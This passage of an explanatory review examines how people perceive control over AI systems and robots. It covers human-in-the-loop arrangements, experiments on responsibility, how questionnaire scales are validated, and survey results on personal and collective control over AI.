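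Participants with one action could also veto it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that vetoes were rare because doing nothing could not resolve the situation. The power to refuse probably adds little to someone's sense of responsibility if refusing would not prevent the harm.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Policies on human oversight often specify a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information, decides and acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes four arrangements, which Ruth's robot can illustrate.

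- *Human in the loop.* A person takes an active part in the machine's operation, often by authorising each decision. The robot asks before every trip and waits until Ruth agrees.
- *Human on the loop.* A person supervises the machine and intervenes only when necessary. The robot announces a trip and leaves unless Ruth stops it.
- *Human out of the loop.* The machine operates without direct human input or intervention. The robot makes its trips whatever Ruth says or presses.
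- *Human in command.* People determine what the system does at a higher level. Ruth's physician decides which medicines the robot may carry.

Reimann and Kneer presented a poster at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology on two online experiments testing whether such arrangements affect whom people hold responsible. In both experiments, participants read about an AI system for hospital triage that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

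In the first experiment, 260 people read a version of the story with the nurse in, on or out of the loop. Responsibility ratings for the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board hardly differed between the in-the-loop and on-the-loop versions, but both differed clearly from the out-of-the-loop version. The difference was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board.

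Lawyers and regulators pay great attention to whether a human is in the loop or on it, but ordinary people seem not to. Reimann and Kneer consider this difference important, arguing that people may see rules that assign responsibility in unintuitive ways as arbitrary or unfair, and be less willing to comply with them. But the participants' view may be reasonable for some systems. Under the ResQu model, which quantifies how much a human contributes to an outcome, a human in the loop and one on the loop can have the same responsibility if timing is left out. A nurse with ten minutes to correct a triage decision has much the same influence in either position, but a driver with half a second does not. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a case in which the human has to act that fast.

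In the second experiment, 520 people read versions that also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Whether the system met these conditions made no significant difference to ratings of the AI system or the nurse, but it did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board. Reimann and Kneer conclude that design failures shift blame up the chain of decision-making.

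The nurse's rating did not fall significantly when the designers' and commissioners' responsibility became more prominent, so "shift" is slightly misleading. People seem to have held more parties responsible rather than moving blame between them. The nurse could therefore remain in a moral crumple zone even when readers recognised that the hospital had installed a badly designed system. The effects on the ratings of the IT staff and the board were small by the usual standards of psychology. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings a factor accounts for, was 0.021 for the IT staff and 0.034 for the board. Because each story either satisfied both tracking and tracing or violated both, the results do not show which of the two mattered.

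These experiments measure how people distribute blame among others, not how much control anyone feels. The participants had never operated the triage system, and a real nurse might judge her position differently. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) found that people attributed more responsibility to another operator than to themselves in all three scenarios it tested, including one in which the automation fully dictated what the operator did and the operator's causal responsibility was objectively zero. Observers' ratings could therefore be a poor proxy for the nurse's own judgment.

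Blame and perceived control are still related. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), people read about someone who was poisoned after an AI app misclassified a mushroom. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party was obliged, and able, to prevent the poisoning. Since obligation mattered as well as ability, people may blame a driver for a crash they know she could hardly have avoided if they think she had a duty to watch the road.

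### How views of the machine enter

A person's view of the machine can also affect perceived moral control. Someone who regards a robot as a moral agent may think it should share the blame, or that it will behave well without guidance.

Faas and colleagues found that participants held the AI about as responsible for the crash as its developer, and interpreted this as treating the AI as a moral agent. They worry that overseers who see an AI this way may wrongly assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. But participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", which could mean merely that the system caused the crash, as ice can be responsible for a fall.

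Many people will say that a machine is morally responsible if asked. In a student survey that Bauer (2026) hosts on *The Experimental Philosophy Blog*, 420 people in Germany read about a fatal car accident. Of those who read about a self-driving car, 44% said the car was morally responsible, while 58% of those who read about a human driver said the driver was. The question about the self-driving car did not mention its manufacturer or owner, so some people may have said yes because they had nobody else to name.

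Banks's Perceived Moral Agency scale measures such views with ten items on morality and dependency. According to the HRI Scale Database, the morality items cover both reasoned and intuitive morality, while the dependency items describe a lack of autonomy and intention. A high dependency score does not show who controls the machine, and people who give it a low score may not feel powerless. For example, Ruth might think that the robot has its own intentions but usually does what she asks.

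People may also infer a machine's moral qualities from how intelligent it seems. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In most of the studies, people read about a fictional AI whose intelligence was high, low or had suddenly increased. Some studies also included a human whose intelligence could be increased by a pill. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the AI or human would be.

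People expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, possibly because understanding moral rules takes intelligence. Later studies therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence included knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation included wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

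Even with this definition, people expected greater intelligence to increase moral motivation as well as moral competence, though the effect on competence was larger. In one study, greater intelligence raised ratings of the AI's moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations and Tom's by 0.56. It also substantially increased trust in the AI but did not significantly increase trust in Tom. In the last study, participants could say directly that moral motivation would stay the same, but on average they still expected it to rise.

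Myers and Everett consider this inference risky because of the orthogonality thesis, a claim by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly capable system need not have good goals. Some philosophers dispute the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and want to act on them. Myers and Everett also acknowledge that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. People who trust a system because it is clever may therefore be right for the wrong reason, and would be mistaken about a clever system without that training.

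None of the nine studies measured whether people felt able to govern the AI, and greater intelligence could strengthen or weaken this judgement. If Ruth thinks a cleverer robot will care more about her privacy, she may feel confident that it will keep her medicines secret. This is trust in the robot's values rather than control over them, though a question such as "Will the robot act as you think right?" would not distinguish the two. She might also think a cleverer robot would be harder to overrule. In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Ruth could therefore welcome an upgrade because she expects the robot to behave better, but believe she would have less power over it if it did not.

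## How questionnaires measure perceived control

Someone who expects an upgrade to make their robot better behaved but harder to overrule cannot express both opinions in one answer to "Do you feel in control of it?" A bad night's sleep or a misread word can also distort a single answer. Psychologists therefore prefer to use a scale, a set of statements that people rate separately, and then add up or average the ratings. A sound scale takes several rounds of development and testing with different groups of people. Many experiments on machines measure perceived control with questions that nobody has tested this way.

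### From a definition to a set of items

Developing a scale starts with defining the construct. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how far people think they can steer and stop a home robot. She has to decide whether "stop" includes sending the robot back to the supplier, and whether a user has this kind of control if the robot would halt only for her son. The researcher cannot tell which statements belong in the scale until she has made these decisions.

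The checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) covers whether the developers defined their construct and whether the final items still capture it. The final items may not, because developers drop items that perform badly. For example, if a researcher removed all the statements about stopping because they were confusing, the scale would measure only steering but keep its original name.

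Next, she writes more statements than she needs, drawing on earlier scales and on interviews with people who own robots. Each should cover only one thing. Someone who can stop the robot but not redirect it would not know how to rate "I could stop or redirect the robot". Experts then compare every statement with the definition and look for gaps. Their approval is evidence of content validity, meaning that the statements cover the whole construct and nothing else. Experts in robotics may still misjudge how ordinary users read a statement, so it helps to ask a few people like Ruth what they think each one means. Ruth might take "I can stop the robot" to mean that she is allowed to stop it, and disagree because her son has told her never to touch the button.

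Under the checklist, the initial set should have at least ten respondents per item, so a draft of 20 items needs 200. The researcher can then run an exploratory factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between all pairs of items. If people who say they could steer the robot round a chair also tend to say they could drive it to the window, but their answers about stopping follow a different pattern, the analysis would suggest two factors. It gives each item a loading on each factor, which is roughly how closely answers to the item go with that factor. The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. One method for choosing the number, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor found in random data would.

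The loadings and correlations also help her choose items. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues flagged pairs of items that correlated at 0.8 or more, which suggests they repeat each other, and pairs that correlated below 0.3, which suggests they have too little in common. They also flagged items that loaded below 0.4 or on more than one factor.

The next step is confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then tests how well this model reproduces the correlations between items. She should use new respondents, because a model found by searching one set of answers will fit those answers partly by chance.

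### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha. The standardised version needs only the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula follows from a model in which each answer reflects the construct plus its own error, and the construct accounts for a share r of the variation in every item. When a researcher adds up k items, the construct moves all of them in the same direction, so it contributes k²·r to the variance of the total. The errors partly cancel out, so they contribute only k·(1 − r). Alpha is k²·r divided by the sum of these two contributions.

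Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80. Researchers commonly accept values of 0.70 and above. Ten items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.91, the figure that Hein and colleagues reported for their ten items on perceived transparency. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even though its items are only moderately correlated.

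A high Cronbach's alpha is not evidence that a questionnaire measures a single construct. A questionnaire might have four items on steering a machine and four on stopping it. If items about the same ability correlate at 0.6 and items about different abilities at 0.3, the average correlation over all 28 pairs is 0.43, which gives the eight items an alpha of 0.86. A researcher who checked only alpha would have no reason to score steering and stopping separately.

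A very high alpha can be a warning that the questions are redundant. In the study of a legal decision made with AI, the six questions about the reviewer's powers had an alpha of 0.956, which implies an average correlation of about 0.78, so each question adds little to the others. Reliable answers can also be wrong. If Ruth has believed for weeks that a dead microphone works, she may give the same confident answers every time.

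### Two constructs or one?

Researchers who propose two scales need discriminant validity, evidence that the scales measure different constructs. Suppose the steering and stopping scales each have four items and an alpha of 0.80, and people's scores on them correlate at 0.72. The two abilities seem related but separate. However, random error makes the correlation between any two scales look weaker than the correlation between the constructs. Charles Spearman, one of the founders of factor analysis, proposed a correction for this in 1904:

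estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

Here the estimate is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.80), or 0.90. Even if both scales measured exactly the same thing, measurement error would limit their correlation to about 0.80, and 0.72 is nine-tenths of that. To produce these figures, a steering item and a stopping item must correlate at 0.45 on average, compared with 0.50 for two steering items, so people are answering the two sets of questions in almost the same way.

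To pass one common test of discriminant validity, a factor must explain more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other factor. In this example, the scales fail the test because each factor explains about half of the variation in its items, but the factors share 0.90², or 81%, of their variation. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, the estimated true correlation is only 0.5, and separate scores would make sense.

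The correction assumes that the errors in the two scales are unrelated, but people who agree with everything, or who are in a good mood, will score higher on both. The true correlation would then be lower than the estimate. Two different constructs can also correlate strongly because they go together in the machines people know. If every robot on the market that is easy to steer is also easy to stop, owners will give similar answers about both. Researchers could check for this by showing people a robot with a good remote and a broken stop button. If their steering scores stayed high and their stopping scores fell, the two scales would be measuring different judgements.

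### Loss of autonomy and loss of control

Chen, Slade, Wang and Marikyan (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to perceived loss of autonomy and perceived loss of personal control. They observe that autonomous technologies relieve people of decisions and tasks but also take away some of their autonomy and control. They defined each construct and developed a scale for it, using several methods and samples. They report that both scales are reliable and that the two constructs are related but distinct.

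They then surveyed separate samples about autonomous driving and autonomous shopping. They regard driving as oriented towards utility and shopping as oriented towards meaning, which is roughly the difference between a task people want done and one they also value doing. Loss of personal control had more influence in the driving survey, while loss of autonomy stood out in the shopping survey.

These results support the distinction in a way that a moderate correlation could not, because the order of two measures of the same thing should not reverse when the technology changes. The results are also plausible. If software chose a birthday present for Ruth's granddaughter, Ruth might mind not having chosen it herself, even if she could cancel the order. If a car drove her to the clinic, she would probably care more about being able to make it brake.

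The explanation in terms of utility and meaning is less secure, because driving and shopping differ in other ways. A car can kill its passenger within seconds, while shoppers can return most bad purchases. People may care more about losing control of a car because mistakes are dangerous, regardless of what driving means to them. Paying household bills is useful, fairly safe and not very meaningful to most people, so a survey about software that pays bills would help separate the two explanations. Some of the contrast could also come from differences between the samples, which other researchers can examine because Marikyan and colleagues offer their data on request.

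Both scales measure loss, which is a comparison with how things were before. Perceived control requires no such comparison, so a low score for loss of control does not imply high perceived control. For example, if Ruth had to wait for a neighbour to fetch her tablets before the robot came, she might feel that she had lost nothing and still doubt that the robot would do what she told it.

### Confidence in using AI

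Researchers have put more work into scales of AI self-efficacy, people's confidence in their ability to use AI. Wang and Chuang (2024), in *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy*, argue that older scales of confidence with technology leave out features particular to AI, such as humanlike design. They took their first items from the literature, removed weak ones with exploratory factor analysis and tested the remaining structure with confirmatory factor analysis. The final scale, based on 314 responses, has 22 items in four factors: assistance, anthropomorphic interaction, comfort with AI and technological skills.

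Wang and Chuang report good fit, reliability and several kinds of validity, including discriminant validity. People with higher scores also reported more motivated learning, as self-efficacy theory predicts. But "comfort with AI" sounds more like a feeling about the technology than a belief about what one can do. Ruth might be comfortable with her robot because she leaves everything to it.

Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, developed a much shorter scale of people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. All five items begin "I'm confident in my ability to". One is about understanding how new AI technologies work. The other four are about learning to use them if necessary, to apply them in daily life, to solve a problem with them, and to use them independently. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to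 35.

The researchers collected 20,173 responses in 17 samples from 12 countries on six continents. Alpha was at least 0.94 in every sample. The formula predicts this, because some of the items correlated at between 0.77 and 0.88, and five items would have an alpha of 0.94 if they all correlated at 0.77, or 0.97 if they all correlated at 0.88. Some pairs would count as redundant by the threshold that Tolsdorf and colleagues used, as expected when four items differ only in their endings. The team chose the five items when designing its surveys rather than selecting them from a large tested set, so the data cannot show whether a more varied set of five would have worked as well.

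The evidence that the items form a single factor is good but not uniform. Oksanen and colleagues used four measures of fit, of which CFI and SRMR met the usual standards in all 17 samples and TLI did so in all but one. The fourth, RMSEA, should be no higher than 0.06 by the cut-off they cite, but it exceeded this in 14 samples and reached 0.163 in France. RMSEA tends to overstate poor fit in models as small as this one, so these failures do not invalidate the scale. In some samples, the fit became acceptable once the researchers allowed for a link between understanding AI and learning to use it that the single factor did not explain.

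A scale may also work differently for different groups. If people in two countries understand an item differently, comparing their averages is misleading. Oksanen and colleagues tested for this in steps, each time requiring one more feature of the model to be equal across the countries. They accepted a step if CFI fell by no more than 0.01 (a CFI of 1 is a perfect fit).

| Level of invariance | What must be equal in every country | CFI across 12 countries |
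|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the factor | 0.989 |
| Metric | Also how strongly each item reflects the factor | 0.988 |
| Scalar | Also how people with the same confidence typically answer each item | 0.979 |
| Strict | Also the amount of error in each item | 0.958 |

Researchers need scalar invariance to compare averages. The scale narrowly achieved it, with model fit falling by 0.009. It failed the test for strict invariance across countries but passed it across five Finnish samples and over time in one of them.

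The average score was 19.3 in Japan and 28.7 in Brazil. Scalar invariance makes it unlikely that one badly translated item produced this difference, but it does not rule out a response habit that affects every item. If Japanese respondents were more reluctant to agree strongly with any statement about their own ability, all five of their answers would be lower, and this would appear in the model as lower confidence. The scale cannot reveal such a habit because all its items are worded positively. The samples from Brazil and South Africa, which had the two highest averages, also overrepresented people with more education and better access to technology.

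In every model that included attitude to AI, a positive attitude was the strongest predictor of confidence in learning to use AI, with standardised coefficients from 0.38 to 0.61. Younger people and people who used text generators at least weekly also tended to score higher. Models with attitude and use explained between 31% and 46% of the variation in scores. In the two surveys that included neither, age, gender, education and employment explained about 15%. Oksanen and colleagues compared the scale with attitudes and reported use, but not with a test of what people could learn to do.

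### Why this is not confidence in control

A scale that perfectly measured confidence in using AI would still not measure perceived control. Such scales cover AI in general, while perceived control concerns a particular machine. Like self-efficacy, they also cover only users' belief in their own ability, not whether users expect the machine to respond.

Confidence in using a machine can rise while perceived control over it falls. A machine that does everything itself is very easy to use because there is hardly anything to learn. If the rental company replaced Ruth's robot with one that had no remote and took no commands, she could feel completely confident about using it but have no control over it.

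The difference is smaller for software such as a text generator. Using one well largely means getting the text one wants, so people who are confident they can solve a problem with it may be judging their control over it. Still, a user can be good at getting useful summaries and have no idea how to stop the program from inventing references.

An experiment could test whether people answer questions about self-efficacy and perceived control differently. Participants would learn to operate a robot, then fill in both scales before and after finding out that its stop button no longer worked. Their perceived control should fall, but they would have no reason to think they had become worse at learning. Similarly, if a hospital trained nurses to use a triage system and measured the result with a self-efficacy scale, higher scores would not show that the nurses thought they could overrule the system.

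### Questions written for one experiment

Experimenters often need a few questions at the end of a session and write their own. The simplest is a single item, like the statement about sufficient control that George and colleagues gave their drivers. *Toward RAPS* (2024), a paper on measuring how autonomous people think a robot is, criticises earlier work for using one question, "How autonomous do you consider this system?", for a concept that probably has several dimensions. The same objection applies to control. Researchers also cannot calculate alpha for a single item, because alpha depends on correlations between items.

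Using several items does not solve the problem if they measure different things. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested a program for people who are bored with the posts an app recommends but cannot say what they want instead. For 14 participants, the AI opened the conversation by describing their feed and offering options to click. Another 14 had a chat panel in which they had to write first. Participants rated four statements about control and three about the sense of agency on a scale from 1 to 7.

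| Set | Statement | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "I felt in control of the browsing direction" | Overall control |
| Control | "Content changes matched my expectations" | Prediction |
| Control | "I could change direction at any time" | Steering |
| Control | "The final content mix reflected my intentions" | The result |
| Agency | "I understood why the system recommended this content" | Understanding |
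| Agency | "I felt like I was actively exploring rather than passively receiving" | Activity |
| Agency | "I had influence over the recommendations" | Influence |

The statement on influence would fit just as well in the control set, and the one on understanding has little to do with agency. The statement about the final content could be true just because the program happened to show what the person wanted. Xie and Qi adapted the agency statements from an earlier study. They report no reliability figure for either set in their methods and results sections.

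Agency averaged 5.43 when the AI spoke first and 4.07 when it waited, a significant difference. Control averaged 5.14 and 4.89, a difference that was not significant. An AI that begins by describing the user's feed helps the user understand its recommendations, so the understanding item may have raised the agency score. That item is very unlikely to account for the whole difference, since it would have had to rise by about four points on a seven-point scale. But the averages don't show how much of the gain was in understanding and how much was in influence.

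Xie and Qi call their null result for control important because the AI's initiative did not make people feel less in control. But their data are also compatible with a modest loss of perceived control. With 14 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI speaking first runs from about half a point lower to one point higher.

A similar difficulty arises in an experiment with image-editing software. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, built a program that lets a user write "make the leaves pop" and receive a few sliders for contrast and detail, already set to suggested values. Twelve people with editing experience edited one photograph with this feature and another without it. They strongly preferred having the feature, but rated their control significantly lower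 when using it. Their answers about control were more mixed when the researchers asked them to compare the two versions directly.

Participants had lost no means of control, since they could still use all the ordinary settings in a sidebar and change or dismiss every suggestion. In interviews, they said they had little insight into why the AI had proposed particular sliders and values. The lower ratings may therefore reflect less understanding rather than less power to steer. Separate questions about understanding and power to steer would have been more informative. Amin and colleagues wrote their own items on trust and control, based on a theory of trust in automation. This is a risky starting point for measuring control, since passengers can trust a pilot they cannot control.

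### When ratings of agency and control almost coincide

In a small study of creative work with AI, people rated agency and control nearly the same, although they should sometimes rate them differently if the two are different constructs. The study, Wang and Pushkarna's *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), tested a program that shows people how it has interpreted their request before it generates an image, story or video. The program presents questions, such as what setting the user has in mind, and lets the user edit its assumptions.

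Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the program for 30 minutes. They then rated how the program as a whole and each of its main features affected their sense of agency, control, ownership and authorship, from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. Wang and Pushkarna calculated the correlations twice, once from each person's average ratings and once from the individual ratings.

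| Pair | Averages per person | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and control | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Agency and authorship | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Control and authorship | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Control and ownership | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Agency and ownership | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Ownership and authorship | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Correcting a correlation of 0.95 for unreliability would probably give an impossible figure. If both measures had a reliability of 0.90, for example, the estimated true correlation would be 1.06. This can happen when the sample is small or when the two measures share their errors, and both are likely here. With eight people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.74 to 0.99. All the averages also correlate at 0.80 or more, perhaps because people who liked the program rated everything about it highly. The individual ratings are more informative because the correlation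 between agency and control stands out from the others, but the 148 pairs of ratings behind the figure of 0.83 come from only eight people.

Some of the overlap came from the survey's wording. At the top of the form, participants read that a sense of agency is "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, and their outcomes". They then rated agency and control in grids with identical rows, and the form gave no separate definition of control. Most participants mentioned control when asked to define agency in their own words, but they had already read the form's definition.

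Two ratings can be highly correlated and still differ in level. For the program as a whole, agency averaged 4.09 and authorship 2.75, although the two correlated at 0.94 across people's average ratings. Of the six participants who rated both control and authorship for the whole program, five rated authorship 0.75 to 1.25 points lower than control. One participant said that agency, ownership and control seemed similar, but that authorship did not change because he was the author regardless. Merging authorship with agency because of the correlation would have hidden the difference.

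The levels of agency and control were also close (4.09 and 3.89), so these participants probably treated the two questions as nearly the same. In the study of bored app users, agency rose and control did not, but the results do not conflict because the two studies asked different questions about agency. Wang and Pushkarna defined agency as a feeling of control before asking about it, while Xie and Qi included a statement about understanding.

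### The call for validated instruments

Tolsdorf and colleagues needed measures of fairness, risk, trust and AI literacy for a study of AI chatbots, but found few validated ones. Of 43 studies of perceived fairness they examined, 19 used a single item and 15 reused or adapted earlier instruments. Only one included even a partial validation.

They then tested four sets of questions on 122 people in the United States. They discarded a widely cited scale of AI literacy because it performed badly, with low correlations in 47 of the 66 pairs formed by its 12 items. A validated scale of trust in intelligent systems was reliable, but its items formed three factors instead of the original four. Fairness questions adapted from workplace research were also reliable, but they formed a single factor, so they no longer distinguished the original kinds of fairness. Alpha did not detect these problems in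 the trust and fairness scales. Their own risk scale was more promising.

The pilot's 122 participants only just meet the standard of ten people per item for 12 items, and the number of factors can vary by chance in samples of this size. The pilot is therefore better evidence that researchers should test a published scale on their own participants than that the original validations were mistaken.

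Tolsdorf and colleagues call on researchers to develop shared scales for the constructs that many studies need, and to record failed validations as well as successful ones. Records of failure would be especially useful, because when a researcher drops a bad scale without reporting it, the next researcher has to repeat the work. They also ask how far a scale should adapt to the kind of AI in question. This is a hard question for perceived control, because an item such as "I could change direction at any time" suits a feed of recommended posts but would make little sense to a nurse using a triage system. A scale general enough for both might have to use phrases such as "in control", which people interpret in different ways. One compromise would be to define a shared set of judgements, such as being able to stop the machine in time, and write separate items about them for each kind of machine.

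Fully validating a questionnaire takes substantial resources, and an experimenter with 12 participants cannot do it. Publishing the exact wording of the questions and the correlations between the answers takes very little effort. Wang and Pushkarna published both, so readers can see that their form defined agency as a feeling of control before anyone rated it.

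## What surveys find about personal and collective control

Surveys about control over AI ask about three different things, often without separating them: whether people can control the AI they use, whether they can control other people's use of AI on them, and whether humans in general can control AI. The same person may answer these questions differently. Ruth may be sure she can stop her robot but doubt she has any say over whether her clinic lets software read her X-rays. She may also believe humanity will keep AI in check without thinking she has any part in it.

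We can call these user control, exposure control and collective control. Only user control fits the definition of perceived control over a machine. Exposure control is mainly about choice, and Ruth would have to influence a doctor rather than a program to exercise it. A belief about collective control is not about her own abilities.

It is easy to shift from one sense of control to another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think-tank post that draws on its author's opinion research, opens with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power, then turns to the public's feeling that AI is making the world less predictable. The drivers have lost some control over a machine they operate, but people can find the world less predictable without having lost control of any machine.

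### Control over AI in one's own life

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, has asked large samples of US adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, two questions about control. *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) gives the wording and the answers from August 2024. The first was how much control people thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". The second was whether they were comfortable with their control "over how AI is used in my life" or would like more. Pew also put both questions to 1,013 AI experts. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the public's answers from June 2025.

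| Answer | US adults, August 2024 | US adults, June 2025 | AI experts, August to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 13% | 23% |
| Some control | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| Not too much or no control | 59% | 57% | 46% |
| Would like more control | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Comfortable with their control | 19% | 17% | 38% |
| Not sure whether they want more | 26% | 21% | 4% |

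Each survey of the public had more than 5,000 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, so a difference between the two years has a margin of roughly 2.3 points. The share of Americans who felt they had little or no control therefore did not clearly change over those ten months, while the share who wanted more control rose. Most of that rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure.

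The experts felt more in control than the public but were about as likely to want more control. The two groups differed most in how many people were undecided. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so the results describe only the experts who took part.

Pew's first question, about *whether* AI is used, concerns exposure control. The second, about *how* it is used, could also cover user control. When answering the second, Ruth might think of her robot's settings or of the software her insurer uses to assess her claims. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, so some people who want more control may want a chatbot that follows instructions better, while others may want companies to stop using AI on them. Pew's figures do not separate these wishes.

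People may also misjudge their exposure control, because they may not notice when they meet AI. In 2024, 27% of the public said that they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of the experts thought that people in the United States did so. If the experts were right, many people who felt able to keep AI out of their lives had already failed to do so. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Exposure control thus depends on something like epistemic control, since people cannot refuse a use of AI that they do not know about.

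In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked people "how much of a say" they thought they had over whether a doctor or other healthcare provider uses AI in their healthcare (*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 2026). Of those asked, 53% said not too much or none, 16% said some, and 17% said quite a bit or a great deal. When asked whether they wanted more say, 63% said they did and 21% were comfortable with what they had.

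These results resemble those of 2025, but they do not show a trend, because Pew changed the questions. It replaced "control" with "say", asked about people's healthcare instead of their lives in general, and added a "not sure" option to the first question, which 14% chose. In 2025, 57% reported little or no control. The later figure for little or no say is 53%, or 62% if the people who were not sure are left out, so even the direction of the apparent change depends on whether they are counted.

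The change from "control" to "say" may itself matter. Having a say suggests that somebody will ask for Ruth's opinion and consider it, even if she cannot make the decision. If her doctor always asked but sometimes overruled her, she could truthfully report quite a bit of say and very little control. Conversely, she might be able to refuse by changing clinics even if nobody had ever asked what she thought.

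### Who feels more in control

Age made the largest difference in the 2025 survey. The older people were, the less control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives.

| Age | Not too much or no control | Would like more | Comfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 66% | 13% | 22% |
| 65 and over | 74% | 59% | 7% | 32% |

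The youngest and oldest groups were equally likely to want more control, though they differed widely in how much they thought they had. More adults under 30 wanted more control than felt they lacked it, so at least 17% must have wanted more despite feeling they had some. Among people aged 65 and over, at least 15% felt they had little or no control but did not say they wanted more. Few of them can have been content, since only 7% of the whole age group were comfortable with the control they had. Many older people seem to have been unsure whether more control would be worth having, and the question did not specify what it would involve.

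Younger people may feel more at ease with AI because they use it more, which could explain the difference by age. In the same survey, 33% of adults under 30 said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. But people with a postgraduate degree were also more likely to interact with AI that often than people with no more than a high school education (46%, against 20%), and they were more likely to report little or no control (62%, against 54%). Contact with AI may teach some people how to manage it and teach others how often organisations use it without asking them. Kennedy and colleagues' tables compare one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show which of these effects explains the differences.

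Men and women were equally likely to report little or no control (57% of each), and supporters of the two main parties differed by only two points. White adults felt less in control (63% reported little or none) than Hispanic (47%), Black (45%) or Asian adults (40%). A year later, Pew Research Center found a similar pattern for healthcare, with 60% of White adults thinking they had little or no say, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. White Americans are older on average, which probably accounts for part of the difference. People who are used to having a say may also notice its absence more.

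Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, about systems that make or support decisions. Participants with a greater affinity for technology considered such systems more controllable, more familiar and less complex. This is a correlation, so an interest in technology may make people feel that machines are controllable, or people may avoid technology because they feel that it is not. The questions were about control by humans in general, so an enthusiast could think that engineers can control AI without knowing how to keep it out of her own medical records.

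Locus of control, a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on themselves or on outside forces, might also explain some of the variation between people. It should matter most for broad questions like Pew's, because these are not about a specific machine that people could judge from experience.

### Can humans control AI?

Pollsters often approach collective control by asking how much confidence people have in institutions. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% when Pew asked the same question in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about the same share as in 2024, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

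These answers reflect views of the institutions more than views of whether AI is controllable. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and Democrats overtook Republicans in scepticism about the government's ability to regulate AI. The technology itself doesn't explain this reversal. People might also report no confidence for opposite reasons. Some might think that a competent government could easily control AI if it tried, and others that no government could, however competent.

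Other questions are about harm. In Pew's 2024 survey, 35% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, and 40% thought the same of AI coming to "think on its own". *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 48% of US adults in 2023 agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. None of these questions is about control. A person who expects major harm may be imagining machines that nobody can stop, or machines fully controlled by the wrong people, such as a criminal or an army.

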